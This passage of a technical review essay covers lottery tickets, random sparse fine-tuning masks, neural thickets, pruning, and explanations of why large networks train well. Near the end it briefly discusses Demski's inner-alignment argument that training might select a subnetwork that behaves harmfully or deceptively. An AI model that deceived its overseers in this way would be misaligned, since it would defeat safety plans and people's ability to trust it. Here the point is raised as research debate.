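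In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured gradients and weight changes at every step in five models. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to alter the rounded values. So it is wrong to conclude that unchanged weights received no training signal, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for about 70% of the weights in one of their models.

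Their tolerance of 0.00001 is also a poor fit for this format. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that a weight can double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. Using a test that scales with the weight's size, they found that reinforcement learning had changed 8% to 64% of the weights, depending on the model. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Both papers also cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that the sparsity disappears when the software stores weights in 32 bits.

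Which weights change in training depends on how pretraining arranged them. Rounding does not explain why different runs change some of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered the weights in certain layers of a model without changing its outputs, then trained it. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers but stayed high in the untouched ones. Updates tended to miss the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions and to land on small weights, where even a tiny change survives rounding. The runs overlap more in which weights they change than in the solution they reach, since *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning move in different directions.

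### Training a random 1% of the weights

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) ran the missing control by training a random set of weights in each of three small models. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on school maths problems, its instruction-tuned version on sorting a growing list of names, and Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths. Before training, they picked the same share of weights at random from every weight matrix. They then ran GRPO for 100 or 150 steps with all the other weights frozen.

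One experiment tried 20 random masks, each leaving 1% of the weights trainable, and nearly all of them matched or beat full training. Of the weights trained under at least one of any two masks, only about 0.5% were trained under both. This overlap is expected by chance, since two random 1% samples share about 0.01% of all the weights and together cover 1.99%. The success of sets with almost no weights in common rules out a single small set that training can't do without.

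They also varied the share of trainable weights, with five masks at each level.

| Weights trained | Number in the 0.5B model | Learning rate, 0.5B model | Result compared with full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 490 million | 0.000001 | – |
| 1% | 4.9 million | 0.0001 | Equal or better |
| 0.1% | 490,000 | 0.001 | Equal, better or slightly worse |
| 0.05% | 247,000 | 0.001 | Equal, better or slightly worse |
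| 0.01% | 49,000 | 0.001 | Much worse |
| 0.001% | 4,000 | 0.005 | Training collapses |

Training a random 1% of the weights also worked better than training the same number in only the first or last layer. However, collapse was more common with random masks than with full training. Adewuyi and colleagues tested no model larger than 1.5 billion weights, and their runs were short. Harder or more varied tasks may need more trainable weights.

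The learning rates suggest how training so few weights can be enough. If a neuron adds up four weights and its sum has to rise by 0.2, training could raise all four by 0.05 or any one of them by 0.2. Each weight is then a "ticket" of its own, but it has to move four times as far. As this would predict, the learning rate in the table rises 100-fold when 1% of the weights are trainable and 1,000-fold at 0.1%. At 0.01% it would have to rise 10,000-fold, to 0.01, which is comparable to the size of many of the weights. The best rate found there was only 0.001, and performance fell sharply.

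### The explanation from few directions

Adewuyi and colleagues explain their results with a more general version of this idea. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's answers only slightly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its answers before and after the step is roughly

½ × ΔᵀFΔ

for a small change Δ in the weights. F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the model's outputs are to each combination of weights. Suppose the outputs are sensitive to only r directions, and each direction is spread thinly over all the weights. A random sample of rather more than r weights will then almost certainly include enough of each direction to reproduce any useful change. To estimate r, they collected the gradients from 150 training steps on the sorting task and found that about 44 directions accounted for nearly all the variation.

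The argument is plausible, but the estimate of 44 is not reliable, because 150 gradients can never reveal more than 150 directions. It also fails to predict where random masks stop working, since 49,000 trainable weights, about 1,100 times the estimate, were too few. One reason may be that the useful directions change during training. The argument also assumes an even spread over all the weights, which was not tested.

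A result from Zhu and colleagues also counts against the claim that only the number of trainable weights matters. They trained only the half of a model's weights that contribute most to its strongest directions. This mask did worst of all those they tried, even though it covered 50 times as large a share of the weights as a random 1% mask. Their usual learning rate was 0.000001, so rounding may have erased many updates to these large weights, and a higher rate might have helped. The result still shows that a badly chosen mask can fail where a random one would probably succeed.

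Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, had already trained random sets of weights with supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't limit each step the way reinforcement learning does. One of their models averaged 62.1 over 11 tasks with 0.1% of its weights trainable, and still averaged 57.0 with 0.001%. If random masks also work in supervised fine-tuning, the main reason they work is probably pretraining rather than anything special about reinforcement learning.

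### Neural thickets

A pretrained model may have so many good solutions nearby that one can find them without any gradients. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding random noise to every weight of a model and measuring how often it improved. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the model's score on a task, m is the required improvement, and ε is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 for each weight. If 20 of 1,000 noisy copies score at least 5 points higher than the original, the density for m = 5 is 2%.

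In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, the density of good solutions around the model rose steadily with size. Gan and Isola call the surroundings of a large model a thicket because good solutions are so close together there. Most of these solutions are specialists, and a random change that improved a model's arithmetic often made it worse at chemistry or writing. This specialisation also increased with size.

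RandOpt is a training method based on this finding. It makes thousands of noisy copies of a model, tests each on some training questions, keeps the best 50 and takes a vote among their answers to each new question. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion weights. The comparison favors RandOpt, because the standard methods usually gave only one answer per question. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, the standard methods reached about 79% accuracy when they also used a vote over 50 answers, while a RandOpt run with 2,000 copies of the same 7-billion-weight model reached 70%.

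Some of the improvement is also superficial. One model's final score on school maths problems was 86.7%. Of that, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

All of this depends on pretraining. RandOpt achieved almost nothing when it started from random weights, and it did not improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights. In a toy experiment, Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves. Thickets appeared after pretraining on many kinds of curve, but a network pretrained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect on lines, and adding noise did not improve it. Gan and Isola see no conflict with the lottery ticket hypothesis, since good starting points can be rare among random weights and still be common around pretrained ones.

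### One explanation or two

Both papers suggest that a pretrained model is close to many solutions rather than one, and both use the idea that only a few directions matter for a task. But their details are hard to reconcile.

Random masks worked in a model with 0.5 billion weights, where RandOpt gave only small gains. A model can therefore have many trainable subsets without being in a dense thicket. Gradient descent can follow a useful direction that random guessing would almost never find. If one random change in a million were good enough, 5,000 guesses would have a 0.5% chance of including one.

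The noise also seems too small to explain the gains if only 44 directions matter. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 moves a model by about 0.001 in any given direction, so it would move the model roughly 0.001 × √44, or 0.007, within those 44 directions. A single step of Adam at the learning rate used for full training (0.000001) moves a model with 490 million weights by about 0.000001 × √490,000,000, or 0.022, in a direction chosen to help. The noise would then achieve less than one ordinary training step. Either many more than 44 directions are useful, or the gains come from behaviour that is unusually easy to change, such as the format of an answer.

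Adding noise to a random 1% of a large model's weights could test whether the two results are connected. The noise would be ten times as strong as when every weight is changed, so that the total change has the same length. If the density of solutions stayed the same for most random choices of weights, the thicket and the random masks would probably reflect the same redundancy. A sharp fall in density would mean that the thicket depends on changing many weights together.

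### Compressing a finished model

Pruning a finished model to save memory is a different problem. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ETAPS, the best recent method. ETAPS removes weights in 32 stages, each time choosing those with the lowest product of size and average gradient. Between stages, it adjusts a small fraction of the remaining weights to compensate for the ones removed. On six models with up to 13 billion weights, it gave lower perplexity than the previous best method at every level tested, from 50% down to 10% of the weights remaining.

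The table compares it with Wanda, which prunes in one step without retraining, on LLaMA-2-7B. Accuracy is the average over seven tests.

| Weights remaining | Perplexity, Wanda | Perplexity, ETAPS | Accuracy, ETAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 60.2% |
| 30% | 77 | 11.0 | 49.2% |
| 20% | 2,226 | 14.2 | 44.5% |
| 10% | 6,477 | 21.0 | 38.8% |

This is impressive compression, but the smaller models perform far worse than the original. With 10% of the weights, a model pruned with Wanda produces useless output yet still scores 32.6% on the same tests, only about six points below ETAPS.

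Even perfect compression would not show that the remaining subnetwork was trainable, because its weights keep the values they learned while all the others were present. Randrianantenaina and colleagues did not reset those weights to an earlier point or train the final mask from the beginning. The ResNet-50 experiments described earlier show that a mask can work well with its trained weights but badly with fresh ones. By contrast, the random masks of Adewuyi and colleagues show that a small set of weights can learn a new task, but the model still needs all of its other weights to run.

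### The missing experiment in pretraining

There is little reason to search for a single winning ticket for fine-tuning if the rest of the model is kept, because training almost any random 1% of the weights works, at least for small models and short runs. The choice of weights matters much more if the rest are removed, as BERT's poor results with random masks show. Neither result shows whether a small subnetwork could have learned language from scratch, because pretraining used the full model in every case.

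To find out, researchers would have to apply Frankle and Carbin's test to pretraining itself, rewinding the surviving weights to an early checkpoint and repeating the pretraining with the mask fixed. They would have to use the same controls as in the test proposed earlier for weight-sparse transformers, and prune enough weights that random masks fail. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since ten rounds of pruning require ten pretraining runs. The test would be feasible on a model with around 100 million weights, but such a model might not behave like a large one.

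An experiment that needs less compute could show when the redundancy appears. Researchers would take checkpoints from throughout one pretraining run, measure the solution density at each, and compare fine-tuning with several random 1% masks against full fine-tuning from the same checkpoint. Supervised fine-tuning would work better than reinforcement learning, because an early checkpoint would rarely produce a correct answer to reward. If the random masks did much worse than full fine-tuning at early checkpoints but matched it at later ones, pretraining would have made the choice of weights, which mattered at first, nearly irrelevant. If they matched it from the earliest checkpoints, the redundancy would come mainly from the model's size.

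## Whether subnetworks explain why large networks train well

Frankle and Carbin conjectured, but did not test, that "SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights." They call this the lottery ticket conjecture. If it is correct, dense networks are easier to train than pruned ones because they give training more candidate subnetworks, and so more chances to find a winning ticket.

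The conjecture is that gradient descent picks out a well-initialised subset of the weights during training, and that larger networks succeed because they contain more such subsets. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, gradient descent might always settle on such a subset, while large networks succeed because their training rarely gets stuck.

### Counting subnetworks

The argument for the second claim starts from the fact that a network with N weights has N!/(k!(N − k)!) subnetworks that keep exactly k of those weights.

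| Weights in the network | Subnetworks that keep three weights |
|---|---|
| 10 | 120 |
| 20 | 1,140 |
| 40 | 9,880 |

Doubling the network multiplies the number of subnetworks with k weights by at least 2ᵏ, which is 8 in this table. In LeNet-300-100, a subnetwork of about 9,500 weights still matched the full network. Doubling LeNet-300-100 would multiply the number of subnetworks of that size by more than 2^9,500, a number with 2,860 digits. It seems that with enough subnetworks, at least one must be good, however small the chance that any particular one is.

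Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, tested how a network's size affects whether it learns a task whose smallest possible solution is known. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A convolutional network with 25 weights can compute this rule perfectly, and Springer and Kenyon worked out suitable weights by hand. But when they trained 64 such networks from random weights, only 3 (4.7%) learned the rule. More than half of the networks with three times as many filters in each hidden layer learned it.

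The wider network contains 45 copies of the minimal design, because there are 15 ways to choose two of its six first-layer filters and three ways to choose a second-layer filter. At most three of these copies can have no filters in common. If each copy independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 13% with three copies and 89% with 45. The observed rate is between these figures, which is consistent with the conjecture but only weak evidence for it.

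Results for several steps of the game show the gap in the argument. Springer and Kenyon tried networks up to 24 times the minimal width, and none predicted three steps ahead more than half the time. A network 24 times as wide contains about 20 trillion minimal three-step subnetworks. Perhaps hardly any of them are good, or perhaps many are but training fails to isolate them. The count can't distinguish these possibilities, because it doesn't show what fraction of subnetworks are good or what training does with them.

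A subnetwork's chance of training well depends on its activation function as well as its starting weights. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) kept the minimal network but replaced the ReLU with other activation functions. In 16 runs each, the ReLU never succeeded, while squaring each neuron's sum succeeded 94% of the time. A quadratic function with adjustable coefficients succeeded in all 128 runs, even with the second-layer weights frozen. Such functions suit the Game of Life because a cell lives with a middling number of neighbours and dies with too few or too many. These networks had no spare subnetworks to choose from, so on this task extra width may mainly make up for an unsuitable activation function.

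### Starting close to a solution

The best theoretical case for the first claim comes from teacher–student experiments, in which one network (the teacher) generates the correct answers for another (the student). Researchers know the teacher's weights, so they can measure how close each student neuron starts to a teacher neuron. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Luck Matters* that student neurons that start close to a teacher neuron converge to it faster. In two-layer networks with spare neurons, the few that start close converge, and the outgoing weights of the others shrink to zero. The proof assumes that different teacher neurons rarely respond to the same inputs. *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021) contains a related proof that gradient descent recovers the teacher as long as at least one student neuron stays close to each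 teacher neuron.

Neither result implies that a neuron is likely to start close to a teacher neuron. The table gives the chance that a neuron with normally distributed random weights points within 60 degrees of a given teacher neuron.

| Inputs to the neuron | Chance of starting within 60 degrees |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | About 1 in 20 million |
| 512 | Less than 1 in 10³² |

Adding neurons increases the number of candidates proportionally, but adding inputs exponentially reduces each candidate's chance of starting close to a teacher neuron. In a network with many inputs, even the closest neurons will start far from the teacher's, so their starting positions could explain why large networks train well only if a much weaker resemblance were enough.

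Closeness to a solution may also be the wrong way to measure how lucky a network's starting weights are. Springer and Kenyon took a minimal network that had learned the Game of Life, flipped the sign of one randomly chosen weight, and trained it again. Training failed about 20% of the time when they flipped one of the original starting weights, but about 90% of the time when they flipped a weight in the finished solution. At least in the one network they tested, a solution with one wrong sign was therefore a much worse starting point than the original random weights.

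Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, looked for initial weights that happen to train well in restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learn which patterns are common in their data. A teacher network with four hidden units and 512 inputs generated the training data. Thériault trained a student with eight hidden units, kept the four whose weights had grown most, reset them to their starting values and trained them alone. A control student had four units with new random weights. The pruned student learned faster at first, but the control eventually caught up.

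The units that learned fastest had started with little resemblance to the teacher's units, as the table would suggest. Thériault concludes that the shape of the loss around the starting point may matter more than the starting values. This is evidence that some starting points are better than others, but not that the better ones explain why larger networks succeed. In Thériault's equations, which come from the physics of many-particle systems, a student with spare units learns each of the teacher's patterns no more accurately than a student of the right size.

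### Starting positions in a readable network

Bebchuk and Shavit could examine starting positions in more detail because they knew what the finished parts of their toy networks should look like. Each network had to compute whether at least one of several clauses was true, where a clause is true if four particular inputs are all on. For every pair of a hidden neuron and a clause, they calculated the neuron's response to each of the four inputs. The finished pattern, which they call a code, has four positive responses if the neuron's output counts towards "true", and one positive and three negative responses if it counts against. A neuron that counts towards "true" and starts with the signs +, +, −, + is one sign away from a code.

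In the full network with 32 hidden neurons, 39% of all pairs started within one sign of a code, compared with 59% of the pairs that became codes. A close start helped, but the other 41% of codes came from pairs that began further away. The ticket's mask and a random mask each left about 37% of pairs within one sign of a code. The ticket's advantage was that more of its near-codes were in the places where codes later formed.

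They also found evidence for the second claim. A network with 16 hidden neurons and 256 first-layer weights formed 46 codes on average. When they spread the same number of weights at random over 32 neurons, the network formed 98 codes and was more accurate. Since the number of weights didn't change, the gain must have come from having more places to put them. But having more places also reduces crowding on each neuron, which would help even if no place happened to start with an advantage.

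Bebchuk and Shavit used these measurements to choose masks. They ranked pairs by how close each was to a code and how quickly it moved towards one early in training. They then kept the weights that supported the best pairs, reset them and trained again. In most comparisons, these masks gave higher accuracy and more codes than SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow. They only narrowly beat magnitude pruning on accuracy. With 128 to 256 hidden neurons, every method tested reached nearly perfect accuracy, which suggests that large networks contain many workable subnetworks.

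The probes require knowing the codes in advance, which is impossible for most tasks. The codes are also unusually easy to match by chance. A random pattern of four signs has a 31% chance of being within one sign of a particular code, but for a pattern of 20 signs the chance is 0.002%. Bebchuk and Shavit warn that their study is not "a completed theory of lottery tickets in general". They expect the broad process, but not these particular codes, to carry over to other networks.

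### More room to move

Extra weights might help simply by giving gradient descent more directions in which to move. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a review of pruning research, suggests that training can use them to "route around" hills in the loss. Take a network with two weights, x and y, and the loss

(x² + y² − 1)² + 0.2 × (1 − x).

The best solution is near x = 1, y = 0. If pruning fixes y at zero, there is also a worse solution near x = −1.

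| x | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with y fixed at 0 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Loss along the circle x² + y² = 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |

A network with one weight gets stuck if it starts to the left of the hill in the loss, but adding a second weight lets it go around. The second weight ends near zero, so pruning it after training barely changes the network's output, even though it was needed for training. This would explain why sparse networks work but train badly, without assuming a lucky subnetwork.

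Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, found signs of this in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained new random weights under a mask from a pruned network, and training settled at a higher loss than the pruned network had. They then searched for a curved path from this solution to the pruned network's along which the loss would keep falling. They found none with the mask in place, but when the path could use all the weights, they consistently found one along which the loss fell almost all the way. A path may still exist inside the mask, but it is probably more complicated.

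The same experiments count against the idea that training succeeds because of lucky starting weights. The loss fell steadily along the straight line from the starting weights to the pruned solution, and it fell in almost the same way from new random weights as from the original ones. Training from either start failed to follow this path to a good solution.

A few extra neurons can be enough to remove many of the local minima where training gets stuck. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) simulated training student networks with 17, 18 and 19 hidden neurons to match a teacher network with 17. They used 10,000 random starts for each size. The 17-neuron students often got stuck at one of several distinct loss values. In these minima, some student neurons pointed away from the teacher's and the others compensated, which kept the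 misaligned neurons from moving. With 19 neurons, the final losses were concentrated near zero.

Success rates like these don't rule out the lottery ticket conjecture, since a student with 19 neurons contains 171 subnetworks with 17. But Huang and colleagues also showed that extra neurons make many of the traps unstable, which would help training whether or not any starting weights were lucky. According to *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026), though, extra width turns only certain traps into saddles, points from which some directions lead downhill.

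*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) counts the sets of perfect solutions and the sets of points where training can stall because several neurons duplicate one another. The solution sets become more numerous than the stalling sets once the student has about 1.5 times as many hidden neurons as the teacher. This comparison is more informative than the number of subnetworks because it includes places where training can stall, but it doesn't give the probability that training reaches a solution.

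### Small changes to every weight

Wentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a post on an AI safety forum, keeps the idea of a lottery but drops the subnetworks. Research on very large networks suggests that training changes each weight only slightly. If so, a straight-line approximation from the starting weights describes the trained network well:

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + the sum over i of Δᵢ × ∂f/∂θᵢ.

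Here Δᵢ is the change in weight i, and ∂f/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight at the start of training. For a network that computes a × b × x and starts from a = b = 1, the approximation is (1 + Δa + Δb) × x. If both weights rise by 0.1, the approximation reaches a target of 1.2x, and the real network outputs 1.21x.

The functions that this formula can produce make up the tangent space. Wentworth treats each of them as a ticket. The random initial weights determine which functions are available, and training finds one that fits the data. A larger network has more weights to adjust and so usually more available functions, but no small group of weights has to be special.

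In the comments on the post, Kosoy proposed a direct test. Researchers would calculate the best solution in the tangent space, which is mathematically much easier than ordinary training, and check whether it performs as well as the trained network.

The instability experiments described earlier provide evidence against this account for ordinary image classifiers. In the tangent space, a network halfway between two trained copies would output the average of their outputs, so it would classify an image correctly whenever both copies did. Two copies of ResNet-20 with an error of 8.3% each could have an error of at most 16.6% at the halfway point, but Frankle and colleagues measured about 90%. The approximation might still work from step 2,000, when this extra error has disappeared. In that case, the tickets would be functions near the weights from early training rather than near the random start.

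### A bias towards simple functions

A large network can also perform well on new examples, even though it has enough weights to memorise its training data. One explanation is that more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so training is more likely to find a simple function.

A single neuron shows how choosing weights at random can favor simple functions. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If each w can be −1, 0 or 1 and b can be −0.5 or 0.5, there are 18 settings. Four of them always output 0, four always output 1, and the other ten each compute a different function. If the training data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), both with the correct output 0, six settings fit, and four of those always output 0. A random choice among the six would therefore produce the simplest function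 two times out of three.

According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a typical large network generalises well if some narrow network can express the target function. This resembles the lottery ticket conjecture because a small solution underlies the large network's success. However, the small network only needs some setting of its weights that expresses the function, not lucky initial weights. The explanation accounts better for why extra weights do no harm than for why they help.

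Sparse networks fail in more than one way, so a single explanation may not be enough. In Frankle and Carbin's small networks, most subnetworks with new weights fitted their training data perfectly but did worse on new examples, so their problem wasn't getting stuck at a high training loss. In the ResNet-50 experiments by Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues, the sparse networks did get stuck at a higher training loss, which a preference for simple functions doesn't explain.

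### Selected or built

Wentworth's post started a debate about whether training builds a model's abilities or selects them from what the random network already contains. The post begins with a popular summary of the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which one subnetwork is already decent at the task and training strengthens it while weakening the rest. Wentworth doubted that current networks start with anything that recognises dogs. Some commenters replied that random networks do contain accurate subnetworks, as the work on strong lottery tickets shows.

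Wentworth answered that these subnetworks recognise dogs only after a mask has disconnected the rest of the network. Before that, none of their neurons responds specifically to dogs, so nothing causes gradient descent to strengthen them. In Wentworth's extreme example, every pair of neurons has parallel connections with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A mask can produce a total weight of 13 by keeping 1, 4 and 8. It can build almost any circuit in the same way, but it would be odd to say that the original network already contained that circuit.

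One commenter thought this standard was too strict, since gradient descent could easily find a useful combination of neurons even if no single neuron responded to dogs. Filan objected to the popular summary on the more basic ground that Frankle and Carbin showed only that a subnetwork can train well alone, not that gradient descent finds it when training the full network. The same weights may change quite differently in the two cases.

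The clearest case of selection comes from networks trained on modular addition. He and colleagues proved that the starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate each neuron. But each dominant frequency is only one wave in one neuron, and adding numbers requires many of them. In Bebchuk and Shavit's toy networks, training completed some promising patterns, abandoned others and created new ones. These results suggest that training selects rough parts and builds the finished circuit from them.

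How researchers should study what a model has learned depends partly on whether training mostly selects subnetworks that already exist or builds new ones. If it mostly selects them, researchers might learn which behaviours are possible by examining the network before training. Otherwise, they need to follow the network through training to see how a behaviour arises.

*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (Demski, 2021) argues that selection could also undermine some plans for making AI safe. A hypothetical second training procedure could produce the same behaviour as the real one on the real training examples, but harmful behaviour elsewhere. If training only selects an existing subnetwork, the one that the second procedure would select is already present during the real training. It does equally well on the real examples, so the real training might select it too. A safety plan that assumes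 the untrained network is harmless and only tries to keep it that way would then fail at the start.

Demski first devised this argument to show that a strong version of the hypothesis was absurd, but later became less sure of this. The argument doesn't follow from Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis, which concerns subnetworks that can learn a task, not ones that already perform it. A subnetwork that could learn harmful behaviour under a different procedure need not behave harmfully at the start. Someone replying to the post also argued that a model would have to be fairly good at deception before gradient descent began to reinforce it.

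### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would add weights without adding neurons that start in new positions. Researchers could take a small network that fails to train, reset it to its starting weights, and copy every hidden neuron. They would halve the outgoing weights of each neuron and its copy to keep the network's output the same, then add a tiny amount of noise so the two could become different during training. For comparison, they would add the same number of neurons with new random weights to the original small network.

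| Explanation | Copied neurons | New random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| More lucky subnetworks | Little or no help | Help |
| More room to move | Help | Help |
| More functions in the tangent space | Little or no help | Help |

Researchers could start with the minimal Game of Life network, since it trains quickly and usually fails. They would need to try several amounts of noise, because too much would turn the copies into new candidates. If only the new neurons helped, Kosoy's test could show whether the tangent space was the reason. The preference for simple functions makes no clear prediction here, but researchers could test it separately on small networks. They would draw weights at random until some fit the training data, then compare the accuracy of those networks on new examples with that of trained networks.

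To test whether gradient descent picks out a subset, researchers need to observe the full network as it trains. They could find a ticket, then compare how its weights change when it trains alone and within the full network. They could also extend the removal test proposed for grokking by deleting one ticket after another. Removing one ticket might do no harm, since the conjecture implies that a large network has many. But if training depends on tickets, the network should fail sooner than one that loses random weights.
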